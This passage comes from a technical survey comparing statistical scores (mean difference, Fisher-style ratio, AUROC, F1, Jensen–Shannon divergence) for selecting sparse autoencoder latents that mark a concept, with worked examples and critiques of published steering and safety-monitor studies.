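B has the largest mean difference despite its poor selectivity. Its firing rates on positives and negatives differ by 0.20, compared with 0.85 for A, but it activates ten times as strongly. The formula doesn't penalise B for being active on 40% of the negatives. D ranks last, although it is active on exactly the same texts as A.

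Strong, unselective latents are common in real SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 latents with the highest mean activation for each part of speech in a dataset of labelled nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents, roughly 18% of the latents on at least one list were on all four. Subtracting the mean activation on a negative set cancels much of these latents' contribution, but their strength multiplies any small imbalance that remains between the positive and negative sets.

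As with the steering vectors described earlier, the mean difference gives the size of each latent's contribution to the average gap between the SAE's reconstructions of the two sets, provided that activations are averaged over tokens and all decoder directions have length one. This makes B useful for understanding what the gap consists of, but not for finding a single latent for dogs.

Mean differences would give D the same score as A if each latent's activations were first divided by their maximum. For on-off latents, this scaled mean difference equals the difference in firing rates. For latents that vary in strength, it depends on the single largest activation in the data.

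SAeUron, a method by Cywiński and Deja for removing concepts from image generators, uses a different correction. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, reuse its score, which, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\mu_{+,j}}{\sum_i \mu_{+,i}} - \frac{\mu_{-,j}}{\sum_i \mu_{-,i}}.$$

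Each fraction is the latent's share of the SAE's total activation on one set. If the two totals are equal, the score is the mean difference divided by that total, so B still comes first. Suppose instead the total is 150 on the positive set and 100 on the negative set, perhaps because the positive images are more detailed. B's means are 12 and 8, so its score is $12/150 - 8/100 = 0$. A scores 0.011, C 0.0067 and D 0.0011, so B drops from first to last.

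The division removes differences that affect the whole dictionary, but D's score is still a tenth of A's. It also makes each latent's score depend on the other latents. Since the shares in each set add up to one, the scores of all latents add up to zero, and one very strong dog latent lowers the scores of the rest. *ESSI* uses the same score and considers only latents with positive scores.

### The difference in firing rates

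Counting how often a latent is active ignores how strongly it activates. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used this approach in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) to look for latents that indicate whether a language model can recall facts about a named person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They read each latent's activation on the last token of the entity's name, so they did not need to pool across tokens.

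Their "latent separation score" for known entities is the firing rate on known entities minus the firing rate on unknown ones. They computed it separately for each of the four types, $t$, and chose the latent with the highest minimum:

$$\arg\max_j\ \min_t\ \left(f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}-f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}\right).$$

A latent with differences of 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.1 for songs has an average of 0.70 and a minimum of 0.10. By minimum, it ranks below a latent with 0.6 for every type. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes latents that respond to something specific to one type, such as the wording of famous film titles. Any measure in the table, including $F$, could be combined with a minimum over types.

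B and C tie at 0.20 on the firing-rate difference, although B is active on half of the texts and C on a tenth. Ferrando and colleagues separately excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. This rule would remove B if B is as active on ordinary text as on the negative set, and it would keep C. The researchers also checked the chosen latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the latent for unknown entities was active more often on these titles and the latent for known entities less often.

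The size of the scores depends on which examples are included. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which the model got exactly one attribute right. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap between its groups of particle-detector events. In "clean" events, under 5% of the recorded light pulses carry a flag for incomplete readout, and in "auxiliary-dominated" events over 90% do. Leaving out borderline cases makes the groups easier to tell apart by any measure, so the resulting scores are not comparable with scores from sets that include those cases.

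Firing rates also miss latents that are always active but differ in strength between the two sets. Suppose such a latent has a mean activation of 10 on dog texts and 6 on other texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets. It separates the sets almost perfectly and has $F = 8$, but its firing-rate difference is zero. Few latents in a sparse dictionary behave this way, though the dense latents and those with bell-shaped distributions described earlier come close.

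### AUROC and the normal approximation

AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative text pairs in which the positive text has the higher activation, with ties counting half. For an on-off latent, the positive text has the higher activation with probability $p(1-q)$, and the two texts tie with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. Adding half the second probability to the first gives an AUROC of $(1+p-q)/2$. This increases with $p-q$, so AUROC ranks on-off latents exactly as the firing-rate difference does, and it also ties B and C.

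$F$ separates B and C because it divides by the sum of the variances. In units of the squared strength, that sum is 0.48 for B, whose firing rates are both close to one half, and 0.16 for C, which varies only on the positive set. Both have the same difference of 0.20, so C's $F$ is three times B's.

Several studies rescale AUROC so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1. For an on-off latent, the rescaled score equals $p-q$. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it to grade AI agents that search an SAE of 131,072 latents for one that represents a given concept. The negatives include texts that are easily confused with the concept, such as English texts about Portuguese when the concept is text written in Portuguese. Each text's activation is the mean of its three highest token activations, which is steadier than the maximum. On a scale of 0 to 100, latents chosen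 by experts averaged 98.9 and the best agent's choices averaged 92.9. The experts' average leaves little room for higher scores, and two latents that separate the test texts perfectly both get 100, even if one does so by a much wider margin.

The benchmark's other activation measure ranks the latent against the whole dictionary on each positive text and averages the ranks. An inactive latent gets the worst rank, 131,072. A latent like A, inactive on a tenth of the positive texts, would have an average rank worse than 13,000 even if it ranked first on all the others.

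*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute value of the rescaled AUROC to compare butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. This score is $2\,|U/(n_+n_-)-0.5|$, where $U$ is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the number of winning pairs. Like $F$, it loses the sign, which suits this comparison because a wing marking found in either subspecies can help tell them apart.

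Like the Mann–Whitney test, AUROC is insensitive to outliers. In the earlier example where one extreme activation cut a latent's $F$ from 9 to 0.17, AUROC stays at 0.95.

Varying strength also has little effect on A's AUROC. If A's strength varies in the same way in both sets, its AUROC stays at 0.925, whereas $F$ dropped to 1.93 in the earlier example. Even if every activation on a dog text were stronger than every activation on a non-dog text, A's AUROC would rise only to 0.9475, because A is active on both texts in only 4.5% of pairs. B is active on both texts in 24% of pairs, so its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.72, depending on its strengths. C's AUROC stays at 0.60 whatever its strengths are.

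For normal distributions there is an exact relation between AUROC and $F$. Let $X_+$ be the activation on a random positive text and $X_-$ the activation on a random negative one. Their difference is then normal, with mean $\mu_+-\mu_-$ and variance $\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2$. If the positive mean is higher, the probability that the difference is above zero is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{F}\right),$$

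where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. Under this assumption the two measures always give the same ranking, apart from latents whose mean difference is negative.

The formula fails for sparse latents. It predicts an AUROC of 0.989 for A, but the true value is 0.925, which is about seven times as far from perfect separation. It predicts 0.61 for B and 0.69 for C, but the true value for both is 0.60. Most of the error for A comes from ties, which make up 14% of its pairs but would almost never occur with two normal distributions.

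Published averages show a gap in the same direction. Ma and colleagues searched for latents that mark reasoning and selected one group by AUROC. Its latents had a mean Cohen's $d$ of 0.830 and a mean AUROC of 0.667. With sets of equal size, $\sqrt F = d/\sqrt2$, so the normal formula gives an AUROC of 0.72 for that mean $d$. This is only a rough check, because it applies the formula to an average.

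### F1 and the cost of low recall

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* selects latents by F1 and counts any activation above zero as "on". The paper deliberately discards activation strength because a latent that responds to several concepts, with only its strength distinguishing them, does not meet the paper's standard for proper disentanglement. The on-off conversion counts that latent's activations on the other concepts as errors.

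F1 ranks B well above C, at 0.60 against 0.33, whereas $F$ ranks C above B. On balanced sets, B has a precision and recall of 0.60. C has perfect precision but a recall of 0.20, and F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The always-active latent with means of 10 and 6 has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. A latent that was always active at one constant strength would get the same score, so on balanced sets F1 ranks a latent that carries no information above both B and C.

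The study also uses a weighted version,

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

in which $\beta$ below 1 gives precision more weight. It recommends $\beta=0.5$ for building a group of latents, where the others can supply the recall that one lacks. At this setting B still has 0.60 and C rises to 0.56. C overtakes B only when $\beta$ is below about 0.45. The order of these two latents thus depends on a parameter that the researcher chooses according to how much a missed dog text matters.

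### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by subtracting the average of their entropies from the entropy of their mixture. Applied to a latent's firing rates on balanced sets, it equals the mutual information between the label and whether the latent is active. This is how many bits, on average, one learns about whether a text mentions dogs by checking whether the latent is active, up to a maximum of one bit.

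Mutual information is 0.108 bits for C and 0.029 bits for B. C scores higher because it sometimes removes all uncertainty about whether a text mentions dogs, while B only shifts the chance slightly. C is active in a tenth of all texts, and all of those mention dogs. When C is silent, the chance of a mention drops only from 50% to 44%. With B, the chance is 60% when it is active and 40% when it is silent.

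For weak separators this measure gives almost the same ranking as $F$. If $p$ and $q$ are close together, expanding the entropies around the average firing rate gives

$$\text{JSD}\approx\frac{F}{4\ln 2}\approx 0.36\,F.$$

The approximation gives 0.030 bits for B, close to the true value, and 0.090 for C. The agreement between $F$ and mutual information on weak on-off latents therefore largely follows from their formulas. This makes the agreement reported by Fang and colleagues, described earlier, weaker evidence for a Fisher-style ranking.

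Among stronger latents, $F$ and the divergence can produce different rankings. A latent active on 80% of positives and 20% of negatives has $F=1.13$ and a divergence of 0.28 bits. One active on 50% of positives and no negatives has a lower $F$, 1.00, but a higher divergence, 0.31 bits.

The divergence can also be computed from the full distribution of activations, in which case it reflects any difference between the sets, whether or not the latent is more active on one of them. If a latent's activation is 6 on every negative text, 2 on half of the positive texts and 10 on the other half, its means are equal, so $F=0$, and its AUROC is 0.5, but its divergence is one bit, the maximum. The latent carries information about the label, but higher activation doesn't consistently indicate that a text is about dogs.

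Estimating whole distributions also takes more data than estimating means and variances. With 50 texts per set and a fine histogram, nearly every nonzero activation gets its own bin, so an unrelated latent that is active on most texts would appear to separate the sets almost perfectly.

### Separability in SAEs and in the models they are trained on

Fereidouni and colleagues used the full distributions to test whether SAE latents separate concepts better than neurons, the individual numbers in a model's own activation vectors. They studied Gemma-2-2B with four SAEs from Gemma Scope, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with one SAE. They used five labelled datasets, each with 4 to 14 classes, covering parts of speech, types of named entity, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories.

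For a dataset with $k$ classes, they computed the divergence among the $k$ distributions of each unit's activations and converted it to a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\text{JS}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 k}}.$$

They estimated the distributions with smoothed histograms of 2,048 bins and averaged $D_{\text{JS}}$ over all units. The results for Gemma were:

| | Parts of speech | News | Emotions | Encyclopedia | Named entities |
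|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| SAE, 16,000 latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| SAE, 65,000 latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |

Every SAE scores higher than the model's neurons on every dataset, including the DeepSeek SAE, which scores 0.698 on news against the neurons' 0.366. The score is the square root of a divergence, which makes low values look larger than they are. On the four news topics, a neuron's score of 0.366 corresponds to about 13% of the maximum possible divergence, and a latent's score of 0.709 corresponds to about 50%.

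At each of the two sizes, the SAE with fewer active latents had the higher average score on all five datasets. Fereidouni and colleagues also conclude that larger SAEs separate concepts better, which holds when the number of active latents is similar. But the large SAE with 197 active latents scored below the small one with 116 on three of the five datasets, so sparsity seems to matter at least as much as size.

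Part of this advantage may come from how the score treats rarely active latents. A latent that is active on only one class automatically gets a distance of 1. C would get 1, although its on-off state gives only 0.108 bits of information. A latent that is unrelated to topic and active on just two news articles has a one in four chance of getting 1, which is the chance that both articles are on the same topic. Sparser SAEs are likely to have more latents that are active on very few texts, while the model's own neurons are almost never at zero. The averages combine these automatic scores with the measured ones, so they are weaker evidence about the latents a researcher would select.

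The study also compared separability with how precisely one can erase a concept. The researchers dampened activations associated with one class and recorded how much more the model's accuracy fell on that class than on the others. Across combinations of model, SAE and dataset, this difference correlated with average separability at 0.77. Because the correlation compares whole layers, it does not show that, within one SAE, the latent with the highest separability is the best one to dampen.

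### Rare concepts

A latent's precision falls as its concept becomes rarer, as noted earlier. If $\pi$ is the share of texts that contain the concept, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a text on which the latent is active is a true positive:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p}{q}.$$

If one text in 1,000 mentions a dog, the odds for A are $18/999$, and its precision is about 1.8%. It marks about 55 texts without a dog for each dog text it marks. $F$ is still 5.25 and AUROC is still 0.925, because both depend only on $p$ and $q$, not on how common dog texts are.

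$F$ and AUROC also rise relatively little with the improvement that would help most. To reach a precision of 50%, A would have to be active on no more than 0.09% of the negatives instead of 5%. This would raise its $F$ only from 5.25 to 8.9 and its AUROC from 0.925 to 0.950, but it would raise the ratio $p/q$ from 18 to 999. Ma and colleagues tried a ratio of frequencies as an alternative ranking. At any given $\pi$, $p/q$ orders latents by precision, but it ignores recall, and it is infinite for every latent that happens to be inactive on all the negatives.

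F1 changes with the ratio of positive to negative texts. With 999 negatives per positive, it drops to 0.035 for A and 0.003 for B, while C stays at 0.33 and moves from last place to first. Mutual information also changes, though less. At this ratio the label's entropy is only 0.0114 bits, and its mutual information is 0.0034 bits with A and 0.0020 with C. C's value is therefore about 60% of A's, up from 17% on balanced sets.

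C's new position depends on it never being active on a negative text, which a small test set cannot establish. If a latent is inactive on all 50 negatives in a test set, its true $q$ could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, and C's precision would then be about 0.3%. To be confident that the precision is at least 50%, a researcher would need about 15,000 negatives on which C is never active. These can be ordinary unlabelled texts if someone reads the few on which the latent is active. The 2% filter that Ferrando and colleagues applied is much looser. For a concept found at one token in 1,000, a latent that just passes the filter and is active on 90% of positives would have a precision of about 4%.

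Rarity also complicates comparisons between concepts. Beattie and colleagues matched latents to ten parts of a fish's body and found that rare parts had lower average precision, which averages precision over the possible thresholds. They suggest that rare structures may need more data or different training methods. But average precision also falls when the latent stays the same and only the concept becomes rarer. For A, it is 0.90 on balanced sets and 0.016 when one example in 1,000 is positive. Some of the difference in scores between fins and eyes could therefore come from the measure.

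### Combined scores

Some researchers multiply a separation measure by how often the latent is active. To find latents that mark objects and motions in models that control robots, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, multiply Cohen's $d$ by the share of samples on which the latent is active. On balanced sets, A and D score 1.54, B 0.20 and C 0.07. C has a higher $d$ than B (0.71 against 0.41), but B scores higher because it is active five times as often.

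Multiplying by frequency lowers the rank of latents whose high $d$ comes from only a few samples. It also penalises a precise latent with low recall twice, since low recall has already reduced $d$. For a rare concept, the factor favours latents with more false alarms, because nearly all samples are negatives and the share on which a latent is active is close to its false-alarm rate $q$.

Minimum requirements avoid this trade-off. When Ma and colleagues ranked latents by AUROC, they kept only those with an AUROC of at least 0.6, a $d$ of at least 0.3 and a significant Mann–Whitney test after correction for the number of latents. The test removes latents whose scores depend on a few samples, without favoring latents that activate often. But the other two thresholds are low, so all four latents, including B, would qualify with enough texts to pass the test.

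## Comparisons on real models and the reasons for choosing the score

We can tell from the formulas which latents two scores would rank differently, but not how common such latents are in a real SAE or whether a researcher who switched scores would find a better latent. Several authors give reasons for dividing by the spread, and a few experiments are relevant to those reasons. Most of these experiments had another purpose, usually to show that a new steering or monitoring method works.

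### The reasons for dividing by the spread

For their safety monitor, Fang and colleagues want latents that respond at a steady level to unsafe text, since a steady response keeps the spread small. Like Zhao and colleagues, they also divide by the spread to guard against latents with a few extreme activations.

This protection matters less as the number of texts grows. A latent that is active on only one of $n$ positive texts, with activation $z$, has a mean difference of $z/n$. Latent A from the earlier tables has a strength of 2 and a mean difference of 1.70. To match that mean difference, the one-off latent would need an activation of 85 with 50 positive texts and 8,500 with 5,000. The mean difference is more likely to wrongly rank first a latent like B, which is strong and active on many texts in both sets. Dividing by the spread lowers B's rank too.

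Dividing by the spread also puts strong and weak latents on a common scale, so one cut-off can work for the whole dictionary. Fang and colleagues accordingly call their score a standardized mean difference. Their monitor loses part of this advantage when it runs, because at each token it sums the selected latents' activations, each multiplied by the latent's score. A and D would have equal weights in this sum, but A would contribute ten times as much whenever both were active.

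The remaining reasons for choosing the score are that it takes few resources and no training. Fang and colleagues need labels only for whole texts, whereas competing monitors learn from texts in which someone has marked each unsafe token. The mean difference and the difference in firing rates offer the same savings, so these are reasons to prefer a simple score to a trained classifier, but they don't help in choosing among the simple scores.

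### A comparison on neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for selecting neurons, rather than SAE latents. They used seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising French text, Python code and the names of athletes. For each task they selected between one and eight neurons, fitted a classifier to them and measured its F1 on held-out data.

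One of the methods was the F statistic from analysis of variance, which gives the same ranking as the Fisher-style score when the two sets are equal in size. Another ranked neurons by their coefficients in a classifier trained on many neurons at once, with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. Optimal sparse probing searches for the provably best small set of neurons, but the researchers stopped each search after 60 seconds. These are average results, taking the best layer for each model and task:

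| Selection method | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Penalised classifier | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The results for the mean difference and the F statistic never differed by more than 0.001, whatever the number of neurons. Dividing by the spread added almost no computing time but didn't improve the results. Mutual information took about 100 times as long and was no better. The penalised classifier was the worst of the five real methods at choosing one neuron and the best at choosing eight, probably because it accounts for neurons that duplicate each other.

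The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences, and the other methods chose from that shortlist. Optimal sparse probing chose from only the top 50. The shortlist kept half of the 2,048 neurons in each layer of the smallest model, but only one in sixteen of the 16,384 in each layer of the largest. It could therefore have excluded neurons like latent D, with small activations and an even smaller spread, before they were ranked by the F statistic, and the two scores disagree most on such neurons.

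Two further features of the study limit what can be concluded from it about the Fisher-style score $F$. In most of the datasets, positives made up 11% to 26% of the examples. When the positive and negative sets differ in size, the F statistic ranks units in the same order as Cohen's $d$, which can differ from the order under $F$. Taking the best layer for each task may also hide differences between methods, since a method that misses a good neuron in one layer can find one in another.

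Based on the results, Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, and suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and a slower method to verify them.

### Two versions of SDCV

The score used in SDCV, the steering method of Zhao and colleagues, changed between versions of the paper. The first version, dated 21 May 2025, ranks latents by the absolute mean difference alone. A later version divides that difference by the summed variances. Comparing the two sets of results would show the effect of the division if nothing else had changed.

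Both versions steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B towards six behaviours: coordination with other AI systems, refusal, sycophancy, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction. Each behaviour has 50 test prompts. In the first version, the success rate is how many more answers go in the desired direction with steering than without it, divided by the number of prompts.

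The later version's abstract reports gains of 4–16%, but in its main table, SDCV raised the success rate for corrigibility by only 2 points, from 28% to 30%, when the steering vector was based on the difference in means. With 50 prompts, a 2-point gain amounts to one answer and a 16-point gain to eight.

The first version already reported gains with the plain mean difference. On Llama, Zhao and colleagues tried keeping 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 latents. Averaged over the six behaviours, the ordinary difference-in-means vector had a success rate of 19.7%. SDCV reached 25.7% with the best setting for each behaviour, but only 21.8% averaged across all four. For vectors taken from a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations, the ordinary success rate was 17.3%. SDCV averaged 18.3% with its best settings and 14.1% across all of them.

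So most of the apparent gain comes from choosing the number of latents after seeing the results. Chance alone can produce gains of this size. If two vectors each had a true success rate of 20%, measured on separate sets of 50 prompts, the gap between their measured rates would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Testing both vectors on the same prompts reduces this error, but picking the best of four settings biases the measured gain upward.

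The two versions also differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the score. The first sets all the unselected latents to zero, while the later one keeps them and multiplies the selected ones by a constant. The range of settings changed from 1,000–10,000 latents on Llama to 50–50,000. The baseline, the ordinary difference-in-means vector, involves no ranking of latents, yet its success rate for corrigibility was 14% in the first version's main table and 28% in the later one's.

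The first version contains some evidence that ranking by mean difference separates useful latents from harmful ones. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the low-ranked latents by increasing factors, steering generally got worse. They did not repeat the test with a second score.

### NExT-Guard and its claim of consistent rankings

Fang and colleagues tested their monitor, NExT-Guard, on three collections of user prompts and three of model responses. Its average F1 was 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on responses, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best competing averages were 84.4 and 77.0 among monitors that work token by token, and 88.6 and 78.0 among classifiers that read the whole text first.

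NExT-Guard's lead on responses comes from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the best token-by-token competitor scored 63.7. On the other two response datasets it averaged 82.1, below the 83.7 of Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, a monitor trained on token-level labels. Its results on prompts are more consistent, and it beat every token-by-token competitor on all three datasets.

These results show that a few dozen latents chosen by a spread-based score can make a good monitor. None of the competitors was the same monitor with only the score changed, so the results don't show whether another score would have chosen worse latents. The choice of layer clearly mattered, since using an SAE from layer 18 instead of layer 9 raised F1 by about 20 points on average.

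Fang and colleagues tested individual latents as detectors of violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning. Latents with higher scores tended to have higher precision and recall. This is a useful check that the score works on real activations, although much of the result follows from the formula, since a large gap relative to the spread usually means few errors.

The paper's appendix reports that this score agrees with Pearson correlation, F1 and mutual information. It gives no rank correlation or count of shared latents, so readers cannot tell whether the scores agreed on 30 of the top 32 latents or on 15. The researchers also left out the plain mean difference, the one alternative that would have tested their argument about extreme activations. If the agreement is as close as they say, it weakens the case for their own score, because a monitor built on any of the other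 three would have worked about as well.

A second version of the monitor, NExT-Guard*, selects latents by F1. It averaged 90.4 on prompts and 82.0 on responses, slightly below the main version. It also keeps 10,000 latents instead of about 32 and feeds them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. To train the forest, the researchers labelled a token unsafe if it came from an unsafe text and activated at least one of the three latents with the highest F1. Any of these changes could explain the difference in scores.

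### Steering by firing rates against SDCV

Morise used SDCV as a baseline for DESSIRT, a method that builds steering vectors from firing rates. The task was to make a model ask a particular kind of question about a debate topic without telling it which kind. The seven kinds included questions about causes, evidence, scope and alternatives. A second language model judged which kind each of 200 questions was and how well it was written.

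On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DESSIRT beat SDCV for every kind of question except those about scope. Morise repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B-IT at two layers, counting only settings that kept writing quality at 4.9 out of 5 or higher. At layer 20, DESSIRT was ahead for five kinds of question and behind for two, averaging 86.5% correct questions to SDCV's 85.8%. At layer 31, it was ahead for five, tied for one and behind for one, averaging 94.6% to SDCV's 88.4%. About three quarters of the gap at layer 31 comes from scope questions, where DESSIRT reached 92.5% and SDCV 59.5%. Several of the other wins are by only two or three points, which is four to six questions out of 200.

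DESSIRT measures the difference between two sets of texts by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their firing rates, so it is tempting to read the result as a win for divergence over a spread-based score. The two methods differ in much more than the score. In Morise's reimplementation, SDCV amplifies a selected set of latents $S$ by a factor $m$. Let $\Delta_x$ be the ordinary difference in means between the model's activations on the two sets, $\Delta_j$ the mean difference of latent $j$, and $D_j$ its decoder direction. Before scaling to length one, the steering vector is then

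$$v = \Delta_x + (m-1)\sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j D_j.$$

The score decides only which latents belong to $S$, not how much each one contributes, and everything in the ordinary difference-in-means vector remains.

DESSIRT discards the ordinary vector and builds a new one from selected latents. It adds one latent's decoder direction at a time, choosing the one that it predicts will bring the firing rates of all the latents closest to those of the target questions. The benefit of a latent depends on which latents are already in the vector. The method also calculates how much of each direction to add and rejects latents that would change the firing rates on general text by more than a set budget. Morise tried two budgets and reported the better result.

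A comparison of the scores alone would keep the formula for $v$, the size of $S$ and the value of $m$ fixed, and change only the ranking used to fill $S$. A separate experiment on safe and harmful responses compares SDCV with a baseline that selects latents by the mean difference. This baseline also builds its vector differently, from the selected latents alone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score either.

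In the safety experiment, the latents that SDCV ranked highest fired at clearly different rates on harmful and harmless responses. Many of the latents that DESSIRT chose first fired at similar rates on both. DESSIRT's steered answers still had the highest overall safety ratings among the methods compared, so a latent can be useful for steering without being a good separator.

### Different scores in the same method

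Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, come closer to changing only the score. They select latents by four criteria and build the steering vector from each selection with the same formula. The criteria are the mean difference, the firing-rate difference, the latents that rank highly on both, and mutual information. The percentages of successful outputs on two of their three tasks were:

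| Selection criterion | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Mean difference | 59.7 | 80.8 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Firing-rate difference | 47.4 | 73.1 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
| High on both | 45.1 | 72.3 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Mutual information | 65.6 | 76.6 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

Mutual information was the best criterion for sentiment on Llama and the worst on Gemma. The third task tests which answer a model gives when the prompt contradicts what it learned in training. On this task, all four criteria were within 1.5 points of each other on both models, less than the typical variation between repeated runs.

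The 20-point range across the four criteria for sentiment on Llama is evidence against a general rule that different scores pick the same latents. If the other settings were equal, the criteria must have selected substantially different sets. Liu and colleagues did not include a score that divides by the spread, so we cannot tell from the table how $F$ would have ranked.

They also tested whether the exact order within a ranking matters. For selections of 100 latents on Gemma, they kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the original top 100. One would expect this if latents just inside and just outside the cut-off are about equally useful. Small differences between scores would then have little effect on a steering vector built from many latents, though they could still change which latent ranks first.

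*MoRFI* (2026) provides another case in which rankings disagree. It selects latents whose activations rise or fall steadily across a series of versions of a model, whereas the mean difference uses only the first and last versions. When the two methods selected equal numbers of latents, only 18–41% of the selections overlapped, even though every latent with a steady trend also had a mean difference in the expected direction. The researchers then steered with the highest-ranked latents that were selected by the mean difference but not by the trend criterion. Only 11% of these latents improved accuracy in Llama, 24% in Gemma and 33% in Mistral. The mean difference was a poor predictor of steering results in this setting, but the experiment doesn't show whether dividing it by the spread would have helped.

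Ma and colleagues come closest to directly comparing a spread-based score with AUROC on SAE latents. They reran their search for reasoning latents with AUROC in place of Cohen's $d$ and found that the selected latents had a comparable average $d$. But the latents in both lists had to pass the same minimum values of $d$ and AUROC, which makes the lists more alike, and we can't tell from similar averages how many latents the lists share. Guo and colleagues compare latents selected by correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients with latents selected using gradients, but they measure the effect of removing the latents rather than how well they mark a concept.

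A search found no study that ranks the same SAE latents by both a Fisher-style score and the mean difference, then checks both selections on new texts. Such a test would take little compute, since all the scores can be computed from one table of activations. The researcher would take the top latent under each score for a few hundred concepts, then measure its precision and recall on held-out texts, including ordinary text in which the concept is rare. If the researcher scored every latent instead of a shortlist based on the mean difference, the test would also show how often weak but reliable latents like D occur.

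### Whether researchers prefer the score

Several recent studies choose a score from this family, including *AudioSAE* and those of Fang, Zhao, Ma, Grant and their colleagues. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for latents that indicate when GPT-2 Small, an early language model, fails to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. It computes Welch's $t$ and Cohen's $d$ for all 24,576 latents in an SAE, but ranks them by the absolute value of $d$.

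These studies use at least four different formulas, so their choices support dividing by the spread in general more than they support $F$ itself.

Rival scores are at least as well established, including in shared tools. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of tests for SAEs and applies it to more than 200 of them. Two of these tests pick latents using scores that don't divide by the spread. The first measures how well single latents, or small groups, identify a given concept. It picks the latents by comparing their mean activations on positive and negative examples, a procedure adapted from Gurnee and colleagues' work on neurons. The second, an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of biology, picks latents by how often they are active on biology texts and on Wikipedia articles.

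Other choices depend on the field and the task. Cassano and colleagues use each latent's share of total activation to remove concepts from image generators, and Beattie and colleagues use a rank statistic to compare butterflies. Liu and colleagues describe their four criteria as representative of steering research, and none of the four is a Fisher-style score. Guo and colleagues list correlations, class-mean differences and tests on individual latents as the usual ways of finding latents. On balanced sets, correlation ranks latents in the same order as $F$, so some researchers may be using a Fisher-style ranking without calling it that.

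These examples show that dividing by the spread is an established option with plausible reasons behind it. They are not a survey, so they cannot show what share of researchers use each score or whether researchers generally prefer the Fisher-style score. No experiment described here shows that this score finds better concept latents than the mean difference or AUROC.

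## High scores from words and topics that accompany the concept

Every score described so far compares a latent's activations on the positive and negative texts. The labels record which texts mention dogs, but the two sets usually also differ in vocabulary, style, topic and source. A latent that responds to any of these differences can score as highly as one that responds to dogs. An accompanying cue is a word, style or topic that occurs with the concept in the data but is not the concept itself.

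The safeguards against chance don't remove such latents, because the difference between the sets is real. A cue latent scores just as well on held-out texts from the same sources and passes a permutation test. Adding more texts from those sources would not lower its score.

### A latent for the word "my"

Suppose the positive texts are forum posts by dog owners and the negatives are news articles about other subjects. The word "my" appears in 90% of the posts and 5% of the articles. One latent is active, at a fixed strength, on exactly the texts that contain "my". A dog latent is also active on 90% of the posts and 5% of the articles. Both latents have an $F$ of 5.25 and an AUROC of 0.925, and every other measure based on firing rates also gives them equal scores.

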